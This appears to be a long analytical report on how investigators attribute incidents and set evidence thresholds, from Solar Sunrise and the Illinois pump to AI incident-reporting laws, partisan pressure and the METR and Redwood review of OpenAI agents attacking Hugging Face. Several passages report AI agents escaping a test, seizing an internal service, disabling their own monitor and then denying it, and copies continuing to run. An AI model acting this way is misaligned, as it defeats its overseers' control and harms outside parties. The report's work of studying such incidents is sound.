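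None of these reasons was strong. The intruders had routed their connections through several computers, including some at American universities, so the Emirates connection showed one place the traffic had passed through but was weak evidence of where it began. The timing was striking but could have been a coincidence. Vatis testified that by early 1999 the Defense Department was detecting 80 to 100 possible hacking events a day, and at anything like that rate, some intrusions will coincide with any military build-up. The method didn't narrow the list of suspects, because the intruders used a well-known flaw for which, according to The Register (2000), a patch had been available for months.

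Ordinary police work corrected the mistake in about three weeks. Harvard handed over its system records. The owner of another computer the intruders had used preserved its old logs and gave them to the Air Force. Route Fifty's *FBI suspects two teens in DOD systems attack* (1998) reports that a small internet provider in Santa Rosa, California, alerted the FBI after the hackers used its system to attack others. Investigators then got a court order to intercept the hackers' data. A memo by the FBI's director, Freeh (1998), records that agents searched two homes in California on 25 February and interviewed two juveniles in front of their parents. Both confessed and gave information about an accomplice in Israel. He was Ehud Tenenbaum, an older teenager who had been guiding them.

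Officials had been more careful in public than some of their colleagues were in private. The day after the searches, the *Washington Post* reported that the timing had alarmed the authorities but that they had no evidence of an attempt to disrupt the Gulf deployment, according to a summary in *Hackers Mount Electronic Assault on U.S. Military Computer Systems* (Democracy Now!, 1998). The suspicion of Iraq was premature, but a public accusation would have been much more damaging while American forces were preparing for possible strikes.

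The military also didn't need to know who the intruders were before it protected itself. US Pacific Command told its staff to install the missing patches, check their logs and stop assuming that traffic from other government computers was safe. These steps made sense whether the attack came from Iraq or from teenagers, and they would have done little harm if the alarm had been false. Vatis told the Senate that the case showed why investigators must not make assumptions before they have enough facts. He was right about accusations, but a system administrator who waited for the facts before patching would have let the intruders keep their access.

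### The Illinois water pump, 2011

In November 2011 a pump failed at the Curran-Gardner water district near Springfield, Illinois. The district's control system had recorded a login from a Russian internet address five months earlier. On 10 November a state intelligence centre issued a report linking the two, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Sorry Vladimir, our bad*. The centre supposed that Russian hackers had stolen login details from Jim Mimlitz, a contractor on the system. A blogger spread the story, which caused a minor national panic about what would have been the first destructive cyber attack on an American water supply.

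Mimlitz himself had logged in while on holiday in Russia with his family in June, after someone from the water district called and asked him to check some data. He told the Associated Press (2011) that nobody investigating the supposed attack had called to ask him about it.

Investigators from the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security went to the plant, examined the logs and spoke to Mimlitz. On 23 November the department's team for industrial control systems announced that it had found no evidence of an intrusion; the pump had simply broken.

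The centre had good reason to worry about a login from Russia and was right to tell other water companies quickly. Even a small chance of a real attack would have justified asking them to check their own logs for strange logins, since such a warning would have been useful and taken little effort. But the centre wrote as if it had reached a conclusion. Joe Weiss, the security expert who publicised the report, complained to The Christian Science Monitor, in *Illinois utility targeted by cybersaboteurs*, that it "never used one word to indicate it was preliminary or raw".

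The centre's worse mistake was not phoning the person whose name was on the login, who could have explained it in a minute. When one quick check can overturn a finding, investigators should do it before they work out whether the probability is high enough. The centre also seems to have assumed that its report would stay with its recipients. Once the report became public, a confidential warning with a low F became close to an accusation against Russia, with a much higher F. Anyone who writes a confidential report about an AI incident should therefore choose words that would still be fair if the report leaked.

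Solar Sunrise and the Illinois water pump are well known because the first guess was wrong, so they don't show how often first guesses are right. The correction in Illinois also didn't show that water systems were safe. While dismissing that attack, the Department of Homeland Security confirmed that it was investigating another suspected hack, at a water plant in South Houston.

### What it costs to dismiss a real warning

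A wrongful accusation usually comes to light because the accused objects or somebody finds the real cause, but a wrongful dismissal may never be discovered because people stop looking. Organisations therefore regret false alarms much more often than missed problems, and they are likely to set M too low.

When a team dismisses a warning, the first harm is lost evidence, because the team has no reason to save the records that disappear soonest. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and the companies that use their models keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the agent's tools, and give them to investigators on request. Public databases of AI incidents can't replace these records, because they rely on voluntary reports and rarely include sensitive material such as a model's chain of thought. Apart from storage and privacy, keeping the records has an F close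 to zero, so almost any suspicion justifies it.

Harm can also happen again. In June 2026, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's on-call staff saw no need to stop a hacking test that had set off an alert. They may have judged the probability of something worse reasonably, but they didn't need to believe the agents were dangerous to stop the test. Stopping it would have wasted some computing time and caused a delay, so even a fairly small chance of serious harm outside the company would have been reason enough.

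Third, staff may stop reporting. Ezell and colleagues describe how aviation and healthcare collect reports of near misses as well as accidents. Those reports are useful because people send them in before anyone knows whether they matter. An engineer who reports an odd log entry and hears that it is probably nothing may not bother next time. This effect is hard to measure in AI companies because nobody can count the warnings that staff never gave. A manager can reduce the damage by telling the engineer what the team checked and why it closed the case.

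### Do false alarms make people ignore the next warning?

Staff may also start ignoring alarms if there are too many. Most of the research on this comes from weather warnings, where thousands of alarms can be compared with what followed. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, estimated that otherwise similar American tornadoes caused 12 to 29 per cent more deaths in areas where the false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher. Trainor and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take protective action, even though their impressions of the false-alarm rate did not match the actual rate.

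Other studies found that false alarms had less effect. In *Crying Wolf*, Dow and Cutter (1998) studied people in the Carolinas who had received two hurricane warnings in one summer. An unnecessary evacuation order for the first storm had little influence on whether they left for the second. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) ran an experiment in which participants decided each night whether to salt roads. Slightly reducing false alarms did not make participants significantly more likely to follow the advice, but giving them the probability of frost did, and it also improved their decisions.

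False alarms make people less likely to heed later warnings in some settings, but not in all. An AI laboratory's security alerts are probably closer to tornado warnings than to hurricane warnings, because they are frequent and the people who receive them often never find out what would have happened if they had done nothing. People can also see a hurricane on television, and a security engineer lacks that kind of evidence. Nobody seems to have measured the effect of false alarms for AI incidents.

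The agency can include this harm in F. Suppose an unnecessary pause makes voters less willing to believe the next announcement, and the agency thinks this is three times as bad as the inconvenience of the pause itself. F then rises from 1 to 4, and the threshold for pausing rises from about 5 to about 17 per cent. That is a big change for borderline cases, but a 75 per cent chance is still far above the new threshold.

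The harm an announcement can do also depends on how the agency words it. If the cause turns out to be a misread table, "We have paused the assistant because it gave some voters the wrong date, and we are checking why" will still be true, but "Hackers have attacked our election" will be false. The first announcement is very unlikely to become a false alarm, so the agency can make many like it.

### When the law requires a report

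Lawmakers have chosen thresholds that differ mainly in how much a developer has to know before the deadline starts. Three of the texts below are law. The other two, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) and the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), are bills before the US House of Representatives.

| Text | What starts the clock | Deadline | Does the developer need to know the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Awareness of a serious incident involving a high-risk system | 15 days at most, 10 after a death, 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Only that the system probably caused the harm |
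| California's SB 53 | Discovery of a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No, except for deception |
| New York's RAISE Act | A determination that an incident occurred | 72 hours | No |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Facts that support a "reasonable belief" that an incident occurred | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No, except for deception |
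| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Awareness of a covered incident | 15 days | No, except for concealment and unintended goals |

Article 73 also requires providers to report immediately once they have established a causal link between the AI system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. This link concerns what the system did, so the provider doesn't have to explain why the system did it. The provider may send an incomplete report first and finish it later. It must then investigate, but it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later work on the causes. The EU planned to apply most of its high-risk rules from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them.

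California's law has been in force since January 2026. It requires a report to include only the date, the reasons why the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened and whether the company was using the model internally, according to the copy published by Counsel Stack, a legal database. New York's law takes effect in January 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have started the reporting period when a developer had facts supporting a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, her office described the deadline as 72 hours from determining that an incident had occurred. A developer can postpone that determination, and therefore the deadline, by continuing to investigate.

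The FRONTIER Act uses the lower standard of reasonable belief. The bill asks for much the same information as California's law and allows the developer to amend the report later. Reasonable belief is a sensible threshold for a confidential report, because a mistaken one does little harm. Requiring developers to name a cause would defeat the report's purpose, because they often don't know the cause for weeks. Ezell and colleagues note that when GPT-4o became excessively flattering after an update in April 2025, even OpenAI could only suggest that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, might have combined to cause this.

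Neither bill had become law by the autumn. Legislators introduced the AI Kill Switch Act as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026, according to its official record. LegiScan's page on the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925) listed the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in early September. By mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). A third proposal, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would give developers seven days, according to *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), an article on Rep. Ted Lieu's website.

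Whether an incident like the July attack on Hugging Face must be reported, and how soon, depends on the details of the law. California's law counts a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or injury, and this attack caused neither. The FRONTIER Act has no such condition. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the bill, reads its "loss of control" trigger as covering any model that breaks out of its test environment. The bill does not define the phrase, and *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, only repeats it. If the commentary is right, the 72-hour deadline would have started running on 5 July at the latest, when OpenAI's responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service. OpenAI would have had to report by 8 July, three days before the agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems. A 15-day deadline would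 have expired a week after the attack ended.

The AI Kill Switch Act might not have covered the attack. Its definition of a covered incident excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a structured test. The government could argue that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that the environment was no longer controlled. Reuters (2026) reported the proposal in *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* two days after OpenAI's disclosure, but the published draft is dated 13 July, eight days before the disclosure. The drafters may not have imagined that agents would attack another company during a test.

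When a reporting trigger mentions deception, the duty to report depends on why the model misbehaved. The FRONTIER Act requires a developer to report a model that uses "deceptive techniques" against it to get around its controls, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The OpenAI agent that removed its own monitor and then told a programmer that it had not would fall outside this trigger if its denial was a careless guess. A company that prefers the innocent explanation can decide that it has no reasonable belief that the model was deceptive, and nobody outside will know there was anything to report. Lawmakers could avoid this by requiring a report whenever a model disables monitoring without permission or gives a false account of having done so, whatever the reason. Developers would report more honest mistakes, but an official can close a confidential report without harming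 anyone.

The fines push developers the same way. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that fails to report could pay up to $1 million a day, while the bill sets no penalty for reporting something that turns out to be harmless. This imbalance corrects for a company's temptation to undervalue M, but it could also overwhelm the new office with trivial reports, since officials would have to review every one.

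Staff whose employer has dismissed their warning would have less protection. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. An employee could still report an incident through the bill's confidential channel for the public. But officials must review reports from developers, while they may choose whether to review those from the public, so the government could also ignore a warning that the company had dismissed.

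Both bills would let the government intervene as well as receive reports. The FRONTIER Act would allow the commerce secretary to suspend a model's development or deployment if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the homeland security secretary could order anything from suspending some accounts to a complete shutdown once the secretary "determines that a covered incident has occurred". The bill doesn't state how sure the secretary must be, but it requires the response to be proportionate to the incident. That leaves room for a low threshold of evidence for suspending a few accounts and a much higher one when hospitals or power companies depend on the model.

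A company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but it would have to obey in the meantime. If the secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. A mistaken shutdown could therefore last for days or longer, and F for such an order should include everything that stops working during the appeal. The company would also have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, so investigators could later determine whether the order was right.

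## What does partisan pressure do to a finding?

People who want a particular answer can argue about the harms counted in the decision rule, but they can also influence the finding before anyone applies the rule. They can choose which incidents to investigate, demand an answer before the work is finished, release only part of the record, quote a conclusion without its confidence level, or dismiss evidence because of who benefits from it, so they rarely have to fake evidence.

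### How the pressure works

Which incidents Congress investigates depends partly on who chairs its committees. Kriner and Schwartz (2008), in *Divided Government and Congressional Investigations*, found that Congress investigates the executive branch more when the president's opponents control it. Control also matters when Congress investigates companies. In 2026 Democrats were the minority in the House, so those who wanted OpenAI's logs of the Hugging Face attack could ask for them but not compel the company to provide them. A letter published by Representative Casar's office also called for hearings and raised possible negligence. In a follow-up, the office complained that OpenAI's 31 August reply was insufficient and that the logs were still missing. Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, could open an investigation himself. He gave OpenAI until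 1 October to answer 16 questions, Axios reported.

The best-known case of a rushed answer is the 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons. Senators asked for it shortly before they voted on going to war, and the intelligence agencies wrote it in about three weeks. They had high confidence that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons, but inspectors found no stockpiles of either after the invasion. The agencies expressed even more certainty in the public version than in the secret one. The Senate Intelligence Committee found in 2004 that they had removed phrases such as "we judge" from the public version and had not named the agencies that disagreed about key evidence.

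A presidential commission reported in 2005 that it had found no sign that officials pressed analysts to change their judgements on Iraq. But it also described an environment that did not encourage analysts to doubt what everyone else believed. An inquiry that looks only for an improper order will miss this pressure.

Whoever holds the evidence can also shape a finding by choosing what to publish. Hawley accused OpenAI of leaving important details out of its August report on the attack, according to CyberScoop. OpenAI may have had good reasons, since a full description of the flaws could help other attackers, but outsiders can't tell whether a redaction protects security or the company.

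People often judge evidence by who benefits from it. *Suspicion Grows About OpenAI's Tale About Its Rogue Hacker AI* (Wilkins, July 2026) described OpenAI's account as a scare tactic. In September, The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, described warnings from Anthropic's staff as a bid for rules that would eliminate the company's competitors. Motives are worth knowing, but almost any explanation of an AI incident would benefit somebody, so knowing who benefits does little to show whether the explanation is true. A possible motive is a reason to look for evidence from someone who would benefit from a different explanation.

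### The American reaction in 2026

Both ends of American politics criticised the government at first. In a Reuters story carried by The Jerusalem Post two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, two Democrats, Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Greg Casar, faulted the administration's limited response. So did Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Amy Kremer, who helped organise the rally before the Capitol riot of January 2021. All four pointed to the president's ties to the technology industry. Technology companies and their executives had given over $300 million to support Trump's 2024 campaign and an allied political committee. The administration had announced in June that it would ask developers to submit models with advanced hacking abilities for voluntary tests.

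The donations are a reasonable cause for suspicion but weak evidence about why Trump did so little. A president who sincerely believed that regulation would give China the lead in AI would have done about as little without them.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September made the subject more partisan. Coxon, a researcher, accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). By a count quoted in The Daily Wire, 22 governors and members of Congress responded by calling for regulation, 19 of them Democrats. On 14 September Trump dismissed the warnings as a hoax and a "sick conspiracy". Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, notes that Trump put them in the same category as climate change and the investigation into Russian election interference.

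*David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI adviser in the White House and still advised it from outside, suggested that someone had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation. He had held a similar theory at least ten months earlier, when Fortune (2025) reported that he blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" funded by billionaires. He could still have been right about Coxon, but someone who explains every warning in the same way cannot recognise a sound one.

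Democrats had something to gain as well. Colvin (2026), in *Potential Democratic candidates race to respond to AI threat amid Trump's dismissals*, describes likely presidential candidates hurrying to show they took the warnings seriously as elections approached. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an order to speed up a state law on independent oversight and "kill switches". Senator Blumenthal cited the Hugging Face attack in a letter as a reason to pass his own bill on independent audits (Senator Blumenthal's office, 2026).

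Much of this argument was about a forecast rather than the summer's incidents. Coxon feared future systems that could improve themselves, and an Anthropic employee who publicly supported him wrote that the risk from present models was low. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face whether or not that forecast was a hoax, but the break-in does not establish that AI will kill everyone. Hawley raised both subjects in his letter to OpenAI, and Trump's word "hoax" made it easy to dismiss both together.

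Both parties were divided. Basu (2026) reports in *Washington's AI paralysis* that Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, rejected an emergency moratorium, while Mike Rogers, a Trump ally running for the Senate in Michigan, wanted to slow development down. John Thune, a Republican senator, was working with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a narrower plan to make companies test for and report catastrophic risks. On the left, Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and punish violators with up to 20 years in prison. Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, asked only for a bipartisan committee with the power to demand documents.

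A person's party was a poor guide to what they thought should happen. More than a dozen Republican lawmakers told the news channel MS NOW that they took the risks seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) found that others dismissed the warnings as a money grab. Some of the division predated the incidents. In March, more than 50 Republican state lawmakers from 22 states had objected to White House efforts to stop states regulating AI, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *The White House’s AI Strongarming Frustrates Fellow Republicans* (2026). NPR's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026) cited a Vanderbilt University poll in which more Republicans than Democrats favoured regulation.

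In November Trump told CBS, "I don't mind guardrails", and said he was open to working on them with Democrats (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails*, 2026). He still did not want rules that would put the United States well behind China, and it was unclear what rules he would accept. His position may have changed only a little despite the large change in tone, since Duster (2026), in *Trump warns against slowing down AI*, had reported on 13 September, the day before the "hoax" posts, that he was not against some guardrails.

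### What the sceptics got right

People who doubted OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack had good reasons in July. OpenAI was the only source for much of the story, and *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026) reports that the FBI declined to comment. OpenAI had also profited from frightening stories before. In 2019 it announced that its language model GPT-2 was too dangerous to release in full, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in the company later that year. John Thickstun, a Cornell computer scientist quoted by Wilkins, argued that when a company calls its model dangerous, investors hear that it is powerful. A story about models clever enough to escape was also more flattering to OpenAI than one about a badly secured test.

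Hugging Face's records and METR's investigation later ruled out the idea that OpenAI had invented the attack. The security company Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* places the models at the top level of its autonomy scale. It is part of a series on exaggerated claims about AI, so the company had no obvious reason to overstate the models' autonomy.

But the sceptics were right that "unprecedented" applied to only part of what happened. Recorded Future found that the agents mostly used techniques familiar from human attacks and that most of their recorded actions were part of failed attempts. The new element was that the agents chose and combined the steps themselves over several days. Recorded Future was more concerned that OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards without strengthening isolation and monitoring to compensate.

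Other critics objected to the word "rogue". Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, told Congress on 29 July that the incident arose from OpenAI's own decisions. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) expanded this argument in November in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*. They count 64 days from the first observed warning on 26 May to 29 July, when OpenAI found the last copy of the research models still running. They argue that an investigation that starts from the model's behaviour risks building the company's defence, because managers can present ordinary failures, such as resuming the tests after a serious alarm, as a mystery nobody could have foreseen.

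Some experimental evidence supports this worry. In Carro and Lagnado's study, participants blamed the human user much less when the AI had chosen to hack. A company that emphasises how much its agents decided for themselves may therefore reduce its own share of the blame, even if everything it says is true.

Nguyen and colleagues go too far when they explain agents' actions entirely by human decisions and treat "misaligned" as a misleading word. Some of OpenAI's agents refused to join the attack while others with the same kind of task took part, and management decisions alone don't explain the difference. An investigator who ignores the models' behaviour could also miss a fault that would recur in a better-run company. But OpenAI both trained the models and ran the test. If its training rewarded agents for probing forbidden systems, as its own report suggests, then a finding of misalignment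 adds to its managers' responsibility.

### Was the September alarm orchestrated?

Sacks's claim about Coxon was partly right, if "orchestrated" means that others helped with the publicity. The Daily Wire cites a researcher who found that officers of three organisations campaigning on AI had reposted Coxon's announcement within 15 minutes. All three had links to funding from Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic. The forum post *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar* (SmokingJoe, 2026) copies a report by the news site Pirate Wires that a public relations firm had booked Coxon's interviews. Coxon had denied working with outside organisations. The Pirate Wires report relied on unnamed sources, so it is weaker evidence than the reposts, which were public.

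None of this shows that Anthropic arranged the resignation or that Coxon did not mean what he wrote. His post accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly. Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, strongly criticizes the publicity campaign but thinks Coxon's fears are heartfelt. A sincere person with an urgent warning has as much reason to want a publicist as a cynical one, so the publicist's involvement is not evidence either way. Even The Daily Wire, which called the resignation an "op", said the concerns deserved serious attention.

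### The 2016 election assessment

Trump's comparison with the Russia investigation is useful for a reason he didn't intend. American officials under both parties have repeatedly reviewed the finding that Russia interfered in the 2016 election, and the reviews show which parts of the finding were strong.

On 7 October 2016, a month before the election, ODNI and the Department of Homeland Security said they were confident the Russian government had directed the theft of emails from American political organisations. In December President Obama asked for a fuller assessment before he left office in January. The CIA, the FBI and the National Security Agency (NSA) wrote it, and ODNI published a declassified version, *Assessing Russian Activities and Intentions in Recent US Elections* (2017), on 6 January.

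| Judgement | CIA and FBI | NSA |
|---|---|---|
| Putin ordered a campaign to weaken faith in the election and harm Hillary Clinton | High confidence | High confidence |
| Putin and the Russian government developed a clear preference for Trump | High confidence | High confidence |
| They aspired to help Trump's chances when possible | High confidence | Moderate confidence |
| The campaign changed the result | No judgement | No judgement |

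The public version contained little of the evidence, because the agencies wanted to protect their sources. The assessment came from ODNI and the three agencies that wrote it, but politicians and journalists were soon often claiming that all 17 American intelligence agencies had agreed on the finding. The *New York Times* corrected this in June 2017.

In 2018 the Republican majority on the House Intelligence Committee concluded that most of the assessment's judgements met professional standards, but that those about Putin's strategic intentions did not. That year the special counsel, Robert Mueller, charged twelve Russian military intelligence officers with the hacking. His 2019 report described Russian interference as "sweeping and systematic" but did not establish that Trump's campaign had conspired with the Russian government. In April 2020 the Senate Intelligence Committee, also led by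 Republicans, endorsed the assessment. It found that analysts had faced no political pressure to reach particular conclusions, and that the agencies had good reasons for their different confidence levels.

In 2025, when Trump was president again, the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, ordered a review of the matter and published it on 2 July. The review criticised the rushed schedule, which gave the CIA's main authors less than a week to write the draft and other agencies less than two days to comment formally. It also criticised the decision to attach a summary of the Steele dossier, a set of unverified claims about Trump that a former British intelligence officer had compiled with funding from Trump's opponents. Two senior CIA managers for Russia had wanted to leave out the judgement that Putin aspired to help Trump. The review concluded that this judgement deserved moderate rather than high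 confidence, as the NSA had held from the start.

The review did not overturn any of the main conclusions, but Ratcliffe announced that Obama's intelligence chiefs had manipulated intelligence to "get Trump". His claim went much further than the review supported, and someone who read only the announcement would not have learned that the dispute was over one step on the confidence scale.

On 18 July Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, went further and alleged a "treasonous conspiracy". She released documents from 2016 in which agencies reported that Russia had not used cyber attacks to change the vote. These documents did not contradict the January 2017 assessment, which described hacking, leaks and propaganda aimed at voters and did not claim that cyber attacks had changed the vote. A spokesman for Obama made the same point.

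A few days later Gabbard released a report in which House Republican staff made a more serious criticism. They argued that the judgement about helping Trump depended on "one scant, unclear, and unverifiable fragment of a sentence" from a single source. If so, high confidence was not justified. But the fragment concerned what Putin wanted, not whether Russian officers had stolen the emails. The attribution of the theft has held up well, but the judgement about helping Trump, on which the NSA had already been more cautious, was weaker.

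The deadline explains some of this weakness. Obama had a good reason to set it, because a new administration might have buried the work. But the CIA and FBI could have met the deadline and still used the NSA's lower confidence level. Their critics would then have had one fewer real flaw to point to eight years later.

### Does party loyalty change what people believe?

When it is uncertain who is responsible, people can rely more on their political views. Jardine, Porter and Shandler (2024), in *Cyberattacks and public opinion*, showed 2,025 Americans imaginary cyber attacks and varied how certain investigators were about the attacker. People were less willing to retaliate when the attribution was less certain, but the size of the effect depended on the suspected country and on their own party. They gave friendly countries the benefit of the doubt more readily than rivals. Similarly, Tomz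 and Weeks (2020), in *Public Opinion and Foreign Electoral Intervention*, found that Americans condemned foreign interference in elections more strongly when it helped the other party.

People can also misread evidence in front of them. In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017), Kahan, Peters, Dawson and Slovic gave 1,111 Americans a small table of results and asked what it showed. Some got a table about a skin cream, while others got the same kind of table about whether banning concealed handguns reduced crime. Among people who were good with numbers, those given the gun table were 45 percentage points more likely to find the correct answer if it matched their politics than if the wrong answer did. The difference was 25 points among people who were less good with numbers. Attempts to repeat the study have had mixed results, so the exact figures should be treated with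 caution. Still, the study suggests that a table of likelihood ratios might not persuade everyone who can understand it.

Surveys can overstate how much partisans disagree about facts. Bullock, Gerber, Hill and Huber (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, paid people small sums for correct answers to political questions. This reduced the gap between Democrats and Republicans by about 60 per cent in one experiment. When they also paid a smaller amount for "don't know", the gap shrank by about 80 per cent. Many people had apparently been answering to support their party, and some of them were aware that they didn't know the correct answer.

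These experiments suggest that an election agency should treat "we don't know yet" as an acceptable answer from the start. If the agency announces a cause early, people may feel obliged to defend or attack that explanation before they have looked at the evidence. However, none of the experiments concerned an AI incident or measured whether voters would believe an election agency.

### The school in Minab

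Political pressure is strongest when people have died and a government may be responsible. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran, killing about 120 children, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). In early March, Trump said he believed Iran had done it. Days later, the *New York Times* reported that a preliminary American military inquiry had found the United States at fault, because the military had used outdated information about a site next to a naval base.

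Who fired the missile is therefore much easier to establish than why the school was a target. American forces were using Maven, a targeting system made by Palantir, which helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. According to Newsweek, press reports citing American officials attribute the targeting of the school to old intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web (2026) reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, did not know what part, if any, Claude had played, and stressed that a human makes the final decision.

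These explanations can all be partly true. If a database still listed the school as a military building, a careful human planner could have made the same mistake without any AI. But a system that proposes targets very quickly can leave people too little time to notice that a photograph is old. In that case the AI and the commanders who decided how fast to work both contributed, even though the AI made no error of its own.

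Each party has an explanation that suits it. Blaming old data protects the software companies, blaming a faulty AI protects the officers who approved the strike, and saying "a human makes the final decision" moves the blame back to those officers. Investigators could learn more from the records than from any of these statements. They would need to know whether the school was on a target list before Maven processed it, what the system showed about the data's age, who raised a warning, and how long the person approving the strike spent on it. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November, nearly nine months after the strike.

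### Anthropic as a supply-chain risk

The Pentagon wanted to be free to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but the company refused to allow their use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, as The Jerusalem Post recounts. On 27 February, the day before the war began, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk, accusing it of being a danger to the military's own systems.

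In the law that Hegseth relied on, the term covers the risk that an adversary may sabotage or subvert a military system, for example by adding a hidden function. Applying it to an AI developer comes close to warning of tampering, so it matters what evidence the government had.

In court, government lawyers argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if the company believed the armed forces had crossed one of its limits. An Anthropic executive answered in a sworn statement that the company had no such access to the models the military was running. The government presented no evidence that Anthropic had actually interfered, such as an altered model, a hidden instruction or a suspicious update.

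The government's argument reflects a reasonable concern. A military that depends on a private model has to ask whether the supplier could change it, and should ask before any sabotage happens. The Pentagon could sensibly check who can update the model, keep a verified copy and test every new version before using it. If the answers were unsatisfactory, it could buy from someone else. A public disagreement over contract terms may indicate a motive for interference, but most suppliers who argue with a customer don't sabotage its equipment. A company planning secret sabotage would also have little reason to object publicly first.

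On 26 March a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked the measures. She found that the government had probably punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, and that the company's openness about its limits gave no legitimate basis for treating it as a likely saboteur. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a designation under another law while that case continued. Neither ruling was a final judgement, and neither court found that Anthropic had tampered with anything.

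The military's conduct is also hard to reconcile with a serious fear of sabotage. Trump had allowed up to six months to phase out Anthropic's products, and Claude was reportedly still running in Maven when the strikes on Iran began. Replacing software during a war is difficult, so this doesn't prove that officials were insincere. But if they had expected Anthropic to interfere with an operation, they had the most reason to stop using its model for this one.

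## Who should investigate, and what should they publish?

Judges considered the claim that Anthropic might sabotage military software. They could rule on whether the government had acted lawfully, but they did not inspect the model. In most AI incidents, four kinds of investigator could do that technical work: the developer, outsiders the developer invites, a government body, or an international organisation that no state controls.

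| Investigator | Access | Independence | Speed | Power to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Everything it has kept | None, because it is a suspect | Can start within hours | Complete, including the power to publish nothing |
| Invited outsiders | Whatever the developer agrees to show them | Partial, because they depend on the next invitation | Weeks | Their own report, after the developer's redactions |
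| A government body | Everything, if the law lets it demand records | Good towards the company, weaker towards politicians | Months, often more than a year | Strong, apart from official secrets |
| An independent international body | What victims and developers volunteer | The best on paper, depending on who pays | Probably months | Complete, for the evidence it can get |

Whoever investigates, the developer has to act first, because only the developer can stop the model and save the records. It is harder to choose who should interpret the records.

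### METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI

The best-documented investigation by invited outsiders is that of the Hugging Face attack. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR took no fee. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says METR never accepts payment for risk assessments, although companies give it access and tokens. OpenAI provided about $400,000 worth of free use of its models. This supported analysis rather than salaries, so it is hard to see it as a bribe, but it made the investigators depend on OpenAI for their speed. They could process 40 million tokens a minute on the first visit and 400 million on the last.

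OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. Six covered the models, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment and collaboration. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the hacking test itself had contributed. That was a reasonable question, but also the one most likely to shift some of the blame to the people who built the test.

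Under the agreement, METR could not investigate whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. It also could not examine the safeguards or the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. Agents went on compromising OpenAI's systems after 13 July, and METR could not look into that either.

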